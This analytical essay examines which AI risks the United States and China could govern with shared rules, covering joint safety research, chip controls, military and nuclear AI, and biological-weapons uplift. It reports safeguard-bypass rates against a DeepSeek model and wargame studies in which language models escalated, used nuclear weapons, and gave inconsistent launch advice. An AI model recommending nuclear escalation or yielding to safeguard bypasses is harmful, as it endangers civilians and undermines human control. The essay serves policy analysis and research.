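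The question about advantage comes from step 4, which weighs the harm against what a state gains by acting without rules. Many safety rules would require a state to give up little of that gain. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, summarises his estimate that safety regulation would add at most 1 to 2% to the cost of training a model. The United States has about 7.2 times China's AI computing power. If only the United States gave up 2% of its computing power for safety, the ratio would fall to about 7.1, and if China did the same, the ratio would not change. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, similarly note that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers while following the same safety standards. A state would give up much more under a rule that slowed development itself, especially if it expected to win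 the race.

Secrets matter because step 2 assumes that neither side will give up an advantage for the common good. In joint work, a side can lose an advantage by accidentally revealing a secret, even if nobody cheats.

The question about compliance comes from step 5. Watching a rival may be hard because, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out, missiles are easier to count than algorithms. But sometimes each side wants the rule for its own reasons. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. China punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that pass to offspring, and set up a national ethics committee. Knight and Singer report that many of China's rules now match European and North American ones, at least on paper. China acted partly because of foreign pressure, but without a treaty. A domain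 that passes the test in this way is close to harmony, and an agreement mainly gives reassurance.

Leverage (step 1) determines who has to be in the agreement. Singer (2026) cites physical security at biological laboratories as a measure that countries everywhere would have to adopt, but thinks the United States and China must build the foundation.

The answers do not add up to a score, because if a harm falls on only one side, no redrafting will create a common interest. Problems with secrecy and compliance depend more on how negotiators write the rule. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let states watch one another while limiting what they could see. Bucknall and colleagues recount that aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, and that the observed country could inspect the aircraft before take-off or supply its own.

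### What joint safety work gives away

Learning how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) suggests weighing how much a technique improves a model's safety against how much it improves its capabilities. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it.

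Let *H* be the damage the United States expects from unsafe Chinese models, and *V* the loss it would suffer if Chinese models became twice as capable. If both effects are proportional, sharing Sheehan's technique prevents 0.25*H* of damage but causes a loss of 0.02*V*, so sharing is worthwhile if *H* is more than 8% of *V*. If the technique instead made models 25% more capable as well as 25% safer, *H* would have to be larger than *V*.

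Some safety methods also improve a model's performance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they rate highly. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as one such method, and RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) calls it directly dual use. In practice, nobody can measure safety or capability precisely enough to apply Sheehan's percentages.

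Bucknall and colleagues offer a more detailed way to think about the problem. They identify four risks of doing safety research with a rival:

- The research may advance what the best AI models anywhere can do.
- It may help the rival more than it helps everyone else.
- It may expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. For example, two countries could not jointly estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack would do to their digital infrastructure without describing that infrastructure.
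- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then consider these risks for four kinds of research. Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety experiments. Evaluations are tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves.

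| Research area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | minimal | minimal | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | minimal | minimal | minimal | minimal |
| Infrastructure | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | moderate |
| Evaluations | minimal to moderate | minimal to moderate | moderate | minimal to moderate |

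Verification scores well because the parties can agree beforehand what to check. A verifier with a model and a dataset would check whether the developer trained the model on that dataset, and wouldn't need to learn anything else. An evaluator, by contrast, might try to discover what data the model learned from. The remaining risks come mostly from checking devices and inspections. Inspectors in a data centre might see how its security works, and a rival that helped design a checking device might build in a way to fake compliance. Publishing the device's design and paying outsiders to find flaws in it would make that harder.

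Protocols look safest because they mostly record what both sides already know. But governments sometimes use international standards to favour their own companies. The paper cites China's use of telecommunications standards as an example, though it describes such misuse as the exception.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers that run safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Evaluations pose a problem because testers' methods for finding the limits of a model's abilities can also make it more useful. For example, telling models to “think step by step” greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later included that instruction in some of their systems. Tests for help with weapons may also contain expert knowledge, and anyone trying to build a dangerous ability can use the scores to track their progress.

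These ratings are the judgement of the paper's 22 authors, who did not measure how much information had leaked from past projects or compare the benefits of the four areas. Protocols may be low-risk partly because they transfer so little. All the authors list affiliations in Europe or North America, and Chinese experts might worry more about foreigners inspecting their data centres. The paper says that its ratings are no reason to avoid cooperation on evaluations.

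Many advocates of cooperation want to discuss testing above all. Sheehan thinks sharing approaches to testing could be one of the most valuable results of talks between the two countries. Knight and Singer propose that governments share how they run tests but not what the tests find. In one kind of test, people with different levels of expertise try to make a compound in a secure laboratory with help from an AI model. The two countries could discuss laboratory security and which harmless compounds to use, while keeping secret how they get the model to help. In Bucknall's terms, this would turn part of an evaluation into a protocol.

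Knight and Singer would treat safeguards the same way. Governments could discuss content filters and limits on use, but not methods that require access to a model's inner workings. Even this might help a great deal. They cite US government research in which standard methods of bypassing safeguards got harmful answers from R1-0528, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. The US government has an interest in that comparison, and the model dates from 2025. But if the gap was anywhere near that large, fairly ordinary filters could have made the Chinese model much safer without making it more capable.

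### Five lists of domains

Several groups have already made quite different lists of domains. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. It held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six domains came up in each. MacCarthy and Schonander propose a short list of technical risks for the first talks between the United States and China. Knight and Singer name three dangers to people in both countries.

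A Strategic Foresight Group report identifies four extreme risks that governments are beginning to address, according to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026). Turobov, Coyle and Harding, in *Moving beyond competition*, a report from Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project, look for domains where cooperation would bring clear benefits and raise few security concerns.

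| Domain | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | MacCarthy and Schonander | Knight and Singer | ICT4Peace | Turobov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks or cybersecurity | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weapons of mass destruction | yes | yes | biological | biological and chemical | no |
| Loss of control | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Mass manipulation | yes | no | deepfakes | yes | no |
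| Lethal autonomous weapons | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Children's safety | yes | no | no | no | no |
| AI errors that damage critical infrastructure | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Agriculture, health, education, environment | no | no | no | no | yes |

Choosing domains by the disasters to be avoided means starting with the worst outcomes and asking later whether states would accept a rule. The red lines campaign does not endorse specific rules and says that scientists and diplomats will have to define them. Its six workshops are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem, because the campaign organised them all. It names participants from the European Union and seven countries, including Britain, India and Japan, but does not mention anyone from the American or Chinese government.

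Turobov and colleagues derived their five domains from the policy documents of international organisations. They collected 714 documents, published between 2016 and March 2024, from the United Nations, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO. They identified themes with help from ChatGPT, reviewed the themes by hand, and mapped which ones the organisations had in common.

The report's sample of documents is a poor guide to what rivals would accept, because the OECD and NATO produced 508 of them, or 71%, and China belongs to neither. Much of the agreement it finds is therefore among the United States and its allies. The report's evidence on cybersecurity includes NATO's decision that a cyberattack could trigger the alliance's promise of collective defence, which is cooperation against a rival.

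The four civilian domains also fail the test's question about shared harm. An American farmer loses nothing if a Chinese farmer gets bad advice from an AI system. Many of the report's examples, such as software that improved trucking companies' fuel efficiency by 15%, show that AI is useful but not that anyone needs a shared rule. States agree easily in these domains partly because little is at stake between them. Turobov and colleagues hope that successful cooperation there will spread to harder domains. It might, but the trucking example is weak evidence that it will.

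MacCarthy and Schonander take a middle course. They start with serious harms but include only those that experts can treat as technical problems. Loss of control isn't on their list, although they suggest the two countries exchange techniques for keeping models inside safe environments.

Mass manipulation appears on three of the lists but does badly on the test. China's early AI rules were mainly meant to control the information AI systems produced and spread, and Sheehan says many parts of its approach conflict with American values on free speech. The two governments could agree to ban manipulation while meaning very different things by it. A government that used AI for covert influence abroad would also have to give up an advantage, and its rival would find it hard to check whether it had stopped.

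Children's safety is mostly a matter for national law, because a government can regulate the services that children in its country use. But a model's training largely determines whether it can produce sexual images of children, and the developer may be in another country. Most governments face this problem with every risk that comes from the model itself.

### Little law where the danger is greatest

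Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for laws, guidance, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They define "AI middle powers" as jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own but still matter as markets or regulators. They found 101 relevant documents across their sample, which includes the European Union, Brazil, India, Japan and Kenya.

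Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas the study examined, which were risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction had a binding rule that required developers to evaluate their models. South Africa had no relevant provisions. It had published a draft AI policy but withdrew it in April 2026.

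The gap matters most for the most serious dangers. The prohibitions in the study were nearly four times as likely to cover what people do with an AI system as what the system can do. Rules on use may work for fraud, where the police can act after the first cases, but they come too late for a model that can help someone make a pathogen. The only binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, mentions neither loss of control nor AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

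The study probably understates how much law there is, because it counts only rules aimed at general-purpose AI. It would leave out ordinary laws against making biological weapons, for example. Schwab and colleagues also excluded defence and national security, where governments publish less, so their results don't cover military AI.

Even so, their findings make the convergence ICT4Peace describes look less certain. The Strategic Foresight Group lists South Africa among the countries increasingly taking complementary approaches to the most severe risks, but Schwab and colleagues found nothing there to converge with. Countries may agree about which risks are serious and still have few rules in common.

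It is unclear how much these countries could change by themselves. The Strategic Foresight Group argues that they have "demand-side" leverage through their markets, public purchasing, infrastructure and energy. But Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over how far such leverage reaches. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and simply give European customers more documentation. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be too expensive.

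If the first view is right, market leverage will do little to reduce the risks of biological weapons or loss of control, because more paperwork does not make a model less dangerous. Middle powers could still set up bodies to test models and write reporting rules before any international agreement exists. Schwab and colleagues recommend closing such gaps in testing and reporting now.

### Why chip export controls fail the test

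The purpose of American export controls on chips, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, is to limit the capabilities of Chinese AI models. That makes the controls a bad subject for a shared rule:

- The United States wants to prevent China from becoming more powerful, which China does not consider a harm.
- The controls exist to affect relative advantage. By Alexander's estimate, as *Contra Scott* summarises it, they could make the difference between an American lead in computing power of 30 times and one of 1.7 times.
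- If China helped to enforce the controls, it would have to reveal where its most advanced chips are.
- Customs records help outsiders to trace chips, but China has every reason to get around the controls, and its companies already rent computing power abroad.
- The United States has enough leverage to impose the controls with help from Taiwan and the Netherlands. It does not need China's agreement, so this is not a rule that the two countries need to share.

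Because the controls fail the test, Washington should not expect Beijing to support them, though they may still be good policy. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants stricter controls and thinks they would not prevent cooperation on safety.

A harder question is whether the United States should offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese action on safety. Relative gains are a reason to consider it, since a deal that protects one side much more than the other may need some compensation, and chips are what China most obviously wants. Sheehan rejects the idea because AI safety requires sustained effort, which a government is unlikely to make as a half-hearted concession. This objection is good for research but weaker for a promise that outsiders can check, such as not publishing a particular model. A better objection, which follows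 from *Agreements Have a Clock*, is that the chips China received would make the agreement harder to police.

China may also find it hard to keep the two subjects apart. A 2026 column in Jewish World Review argues that Chinese officials already take the risks of AI seriously, but need persuading that safety is not an excuse to hold their country back. It cites the research group Concordia AI, which found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. According to Knight and Singer, when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and chip controls.

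Limits on open-weight models are harder to judge. In *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now*, Casper thinks both countries have a growing interest in overseeing the most capable of these models. The harm is certainly shared, but a ban on publishing weights would hurt China much more than the United States because Chinese developers mostly publish theirs. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want to keep such a ban out of the talks, but they would welcome joint work on safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

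## Nuclear weapons and other military decisions

The American and Chinese governments already have something like a shared rule about AI and nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use these weapons, and in November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi reportedly extended the idea to other military decisions. Even when people make every decision, AI systems could cause inadvertent escalation by giving them bad information or leaving them too little time. This is more likely than a computer launching missiles by itself, which is the danger people usually picture.

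### How a false alarm could lead to war

Suppose that China is holding a large naval exercise near Taiwan, with American aircraft carriers close by. Neither government wants a war.

1. At 2:00 an American AI system that studies satellite images reports that Chinese missile launchers have left their bases, and warns of an attack. In fact Chinese commanders have moved the launchers to protect them from an American strike.
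2. At 2:05 an American commander, who has seen the system make correct reports for weeks, puts bombers on alert.
3. At 2:08 a Chinese AI system detects the bombers and recommends preparing missiles for launch. A Chinese general agrees.
4. At 2:12 the American system detects those preparations and warns of an attack again.
5. At 2:15 advisers tell the American president that two warnings agree and that he has ten minutes to decide.

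A person approved every military step. But the first warning was false, the commander relied on it too much, the two systems reacted to each other, and the president had almost no time to learn any of this.

The president's advisers also made a mistake about probability. Suppose the chance that China is about to attack on such a night is 1 in 1,000, and that the American system detects 99% of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1% of nights without an attack. After one alarm, the chance of an attack is still only about 9%, because false alarms are much more common than attacks. A second alarm from an equally accurate, independent source would raise it to about 91%. But the warning at 2:12 was not independent, since China was responding to the American bombers and would have done so whether or not it had planned an attack. The chance was therefore still about 9%, and the advisers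 needed time to work that out.

In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had the time and the nerve to disregard a computer warning of an American missile attack. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that as militaries rely more on AI for early warning, they may lose the opportunity for this kind of human judgment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an AI race would speed up military AI and shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, possibly to the point where governments let AI decide whether to launch.

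Conventional war has already become faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes how 20 people in an American army corps, using the Maven Smart System to help identify targets, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

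Kahn and colleagues also tested how far people trust a machine's advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young people from the general public in nine countries. Members of the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials in the easier rounds, where they could check the answer for themselves.

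The cadets were less prone to this error and changed their answers only a little over half as often as the public. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when told that the adviser was well tested, which made almost no difference to the public. Training may explain this, but the cadets also needed advice less, since they got 77% of answers right in practice rounds and the public got 52%. Another limit of the experiment is that nobody in it was tired or afraid.

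People can also trust a machine too little. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

Better AI could make false alarms rarer. If the system in the example gave a false alarm on only 0.1% of nights, an alarm would mean a roughly 50% chance of attack instead of 9%. Some scholars therefore expect AI to give leaders more time by warning them earlier and more accurately. But earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite has found that people check a machine less carefully when it is almost always right. They may therefore fail to question an error from a warning system that errs only once in ten years.

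### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also studied what advice AI would give. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, though peaceful actions were more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found much the same behavior in 12 newer models.

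In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions.

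In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. When it played against itself in a crisis without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

Payne's games also produced inadvertent escalation. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model, so its opponent could not tell the accident from a decision. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, but in the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme and the simulation escalated it to all-out war.

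The game rewarded escalation, however. Whichever side chose the more violent action gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to draw firm statistical conclusions.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models each advise a country on the last move of a board game. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, so a launch guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions were to win and didn't mention civilians. Touchent ran three versions of the game in four languages, 30 times each. GPT-5.2 launched in 93% to 100% of runs, even in the version where its country was going to win anyway.

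Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant, and its choice depended on language. In an evenly balanced game, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. In another test, where the model's country was well ahead, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which the model had to reason. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. Touchent did not test Chinese, but American and Chinese officers would presumably question their systems in different languages, so even the same model might advise them differently.

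The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. It varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time but threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers. The combined rate of threats and use averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. In a small sample with China as the country, a quarter of the answers cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

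All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It almost always launched in Touchent's game, used tactical weapons in 64% of its games in Payne's study, and almost never chose nuclear use in Jensen and colleagues' study. These rates count different things, but most of the gap must come from the studies' different rules, so none of them can be used to predict what the model would advise in a real crisis. The simulations also leave out the officials who would question the advice and the fear a leader would feel. Jensen and colleagues' study has no human answers for comparison, and developers have since released newer models.

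Inconsistency is the most useful finding because measuring it doesn't require guessing what a good answer would be. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in at least one other. An officer who had only minutes to decide and asked once would not know that asking again might reverse the advice.

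### What the presidents agreed

*The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, describes the agreement that Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 as brief and non-binding. In its account, the agreement was a narrow promise that a human, not AI, should decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues describe a broader promise, under which the two countries would also avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. The narrow version would allow the American warning system in the scenario above, but the broader one might rule it out.

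The understanding of November 2026 is vaguer still. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should “always be involved in any military decisions” that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he limited this to “major” military actions but did not define them. No written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

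Neither understanding defines human control. A system with a human “in the loop” acts only after a person approves, while one with a human “on the loop” acts unless a person stops it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that states share no definition of these terms and that many have not made their positions clear. The table applies each version of the promises to four cases.

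| What a state does | 2024, narrow version | 2024, broader version | 2026, as Bessent describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer launches nuclear missiles without approval | breach | breach | breach |
| AI interprets the warnings and the president decides | allowed | probably a breach | allowed |
| Sensors that detect an attack pass launch authority to a junior officer | allowed | breach if the system uses AI | allowed |
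| An officer launches a thousand drones that pick their own targets | not covered | not covered | unclear |

The third case is a real system, Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch (Schwartz and Horowitz, *Out of the Loop*, 2025). A human still made the decision, so Dead Hand would have met the narrow promise.

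The president in the scenario also met it. For meaningful control, he would have needed time, a source of information independent of the first alarm, and advisers who knew how the system tends to fail. The promises require none of these. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but “woefully insufficient”.

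### Harmony or cooperation

MacCarthy and Schonander's description of the 2024 understanding implies that it was harmony. There is good reason to agree with them, because few leaders want a computer to make their most important decision. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form to keep humans in control. Most of the seven did so without a bargain with a rival.

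Schwartz and Horowitz found a reason a leader might still want to automate a nuclear threat. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. It becomes more believable if a computer will carry it out regardless, much as a driver in a game of Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. In all three groups, they found some evidence that automating a nuclear threat made it more credible or more effective than other explicit nuclear threats, though the results were not consistent.

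Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with a vague threat, they made the British public see Russia as more dangerous and want to spend more on defence. Still, a state that expects to win confrontations with such threats gives something up by promising human control, so the promise counts as cooperation in Keohane's sense.

For the United States and China, the narrow promise is still close to harmony, since neither has shown any sign of wanting to let a computer make the final decision. It may be useful as reassurance, because a government that believed its rival had automated its missiles would be quicker to treat an alarm as real. The broader promise would be cooperation, because both countries would have to do without systems their militaries may want. Bessent's remark that the Shenzhen understanding had “nothing to do with competition” suggests he does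 not expect the United States to give up anything for it.

### Sharing a lock

According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States could share permissive action links, its locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union because both countries clearly benefited from preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The United States had no need to inspect Soviet warheads afterwards, because the Soviet government had its own reasons to keep its officers from using them without permission.

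Some safeguards against AI mistakes are equally simple. The United States could tell China that it never raises the alert level of its nuclear forces until two kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radar, have independently detected an attack. It could also explain how it trains officers to question a machine's advice. West Point's results are already public, and a Chinese academy could repeat the experiment. But sharing the warning model itself would show China which signs American analysts look for and how to hide them.

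The precedent is limited, though, because a permissive action link only stops people who have no authority to use the weapon, so it would not stop a president who believes a false warning.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. They offer a much larger military advantage than automating a nuclear arsenal would. An autonomous drone can keep operating when the enemy jams its radio link, which would make a piloted drone useless, and one officer can send out many more autonomous drones than piloted ones. If two sides use such weapons, fighting could also start before anyone could intervene.

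The week of the Shenzhen meeting, states were discussing these weapons at a UN conference in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty.

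The UN arms conference did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, on the last day, refused to accept the word “negotiate” in the final report. States instead agreed to “elaborate, by consensus, an instrument” and left its content and legal status open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

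In Geneva, the American government therefore opposed a mandate for binding rules in the same week that, according to Bessent, its president agreed with Xi that humans must take part in major military decisions. The two positions are compatible if the Shenzhen understanding places no new limits on the United States and a treaty would. American policy already requires human judgment over the use of force, but the government can change that policy whenever it likes.

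China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper for the same forum, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, meaning those with features such as no human control at any stage and no way to stop them after launch. Few militaries would want a weapon they could not stop, so China could support that ban and still build most of the autonomous weapons it might want.

The five-question test gives very different results for the two subjects.

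| Question | Human control of nuclear use | Limits on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Would the harm hit all parties? | yes, a false alarm in one country can destroy both | partly, most of it falls on the countries where the fighting takes place |
| Would the rule cost little advantage? | yes, mainly the power to make automated threats | no |
| Could they work on it without giving away secrets? | yes for procedures, no for warning systems | only for general principles |
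| Could they see compliance, or would they comply anyway? | they could not see it, but would mostly comply anyway | no to both |
| Could the few states with leverage make it work? | only with Russia and the other nuclear powers | doubtful, since many countries can build drones |

Compliance is difficult to verify for both nuclear weapons and other military decisions because it depends on software. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step overnight. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that end in catastrophic escalation. This difficulty matters less for nuclear launches, because a state that secretly removed human control would mostly endanger itself, whereas a state that secretly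 removed pilots' control over its drones might win a battle.

Leverage over AI is also a poor guide to which countries must join a nuclear rule. Russia has little of the world's AI computing power, but it and the United States own most of the world's nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a semi-automated nuclear retaliation system, with Cold War technology, so Russia would not need a frontier model or Nvidia chips to automate its arsenal. Even if the United States and China kept their promises, they could still face a war started by a false alarm in Russia.

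## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Governments can agree on biological weapons more easily than on cyberattacks, because travellers would probably carry a contagious virus back to the country that released it. By contrast, a government can learn a great deal by hacking a rival, usually without harming its own people. Even so, the Soviet Union once violated a treaty against biological weapons on an enormous scale.

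The weight *k* that a state places on its rival's gains helps explain the difference. As in the earlier pandemic example, a disease that harms both countries equally is a loss to any state with a *k* below 1. But suppose a hacking operation earns the attacker 10 and costs the rival 12. The operation is worth 10 + 12*k* to the attacker, which is positive even if the attacker doesn't care about the rival. If both countries hack each other, each ends up 2 worse off than if neither did. A ban would help both, but each could gain 10 by secretly breaking it.

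This reasoning is weaker for toxins and anthrax, which do not spread easily from person to person, so a state could use them with less risk to itself. It also does not apply to some terrorists, who have no wish to protect their own country. The United States and China most clearly share an interest in keeping contagious pathogens away from non-state actors.

### How much AI helps

A small group that wanted to make a pathogen would need knowledge, materials and laboratory skill. AI models can explain published research, help plan a project and suggest why an experiment failed. AI agents can increasingly operate biological design software by themselves, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. This lets more people use the software and lets experts try far more designs.

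Researchers call the difference AI makes "uplift", and usually measure it by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters switched off. The participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

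Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the researchers could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of finishing or cut it by three quarters. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through almost all the intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

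*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people can solve at a computer. Its 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

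One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the problem. They reread the AI conversations and laboratory notebooks from the 2025 trial, focusing on a step where participants had to choose the right DNA materials. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a workable plan for their last attempt.

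Twelve of the 56 people (21%) succeeded at this task. Among the 29 who had a workable plan, the success rate was 41%, so bad advice from the models probably explains some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. Still, the other 17 people with a workable plan failed in the laboratory.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) also think that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, as they explain in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The example shows that a determined amateur can follow difficult instructions, but it is weaker evidence about pathogens, which have to be kept alive.

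*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, points out that people with some training may benefit more from AI than novices because they can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Before announcing its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience to write a plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the plan fail. Nobody produced a complete plan, but those written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The groups had only 12 and 10 members, and an even older model had done better than Opus 4.6, so chance may account for some of the difference.

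Two months later, Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model could help people make known weapons but still fell short of helping them create new ones, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

These findings do not give the probability of an attack. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The upper end of Hong's pooled estimate, for models now well over a year old, was about half that uplift. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned in October that AI could “change the stakes” on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*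 (2026).

### Screening, testing and laboratory security

It is easier to stop a terrorist from making a pathogen than to stop a government. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis which argues that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other states mostly have to rely on deterrence against a state programme. Governments also give up less under rules aimed at terrorists, because no government needs terrorists to have a virus.

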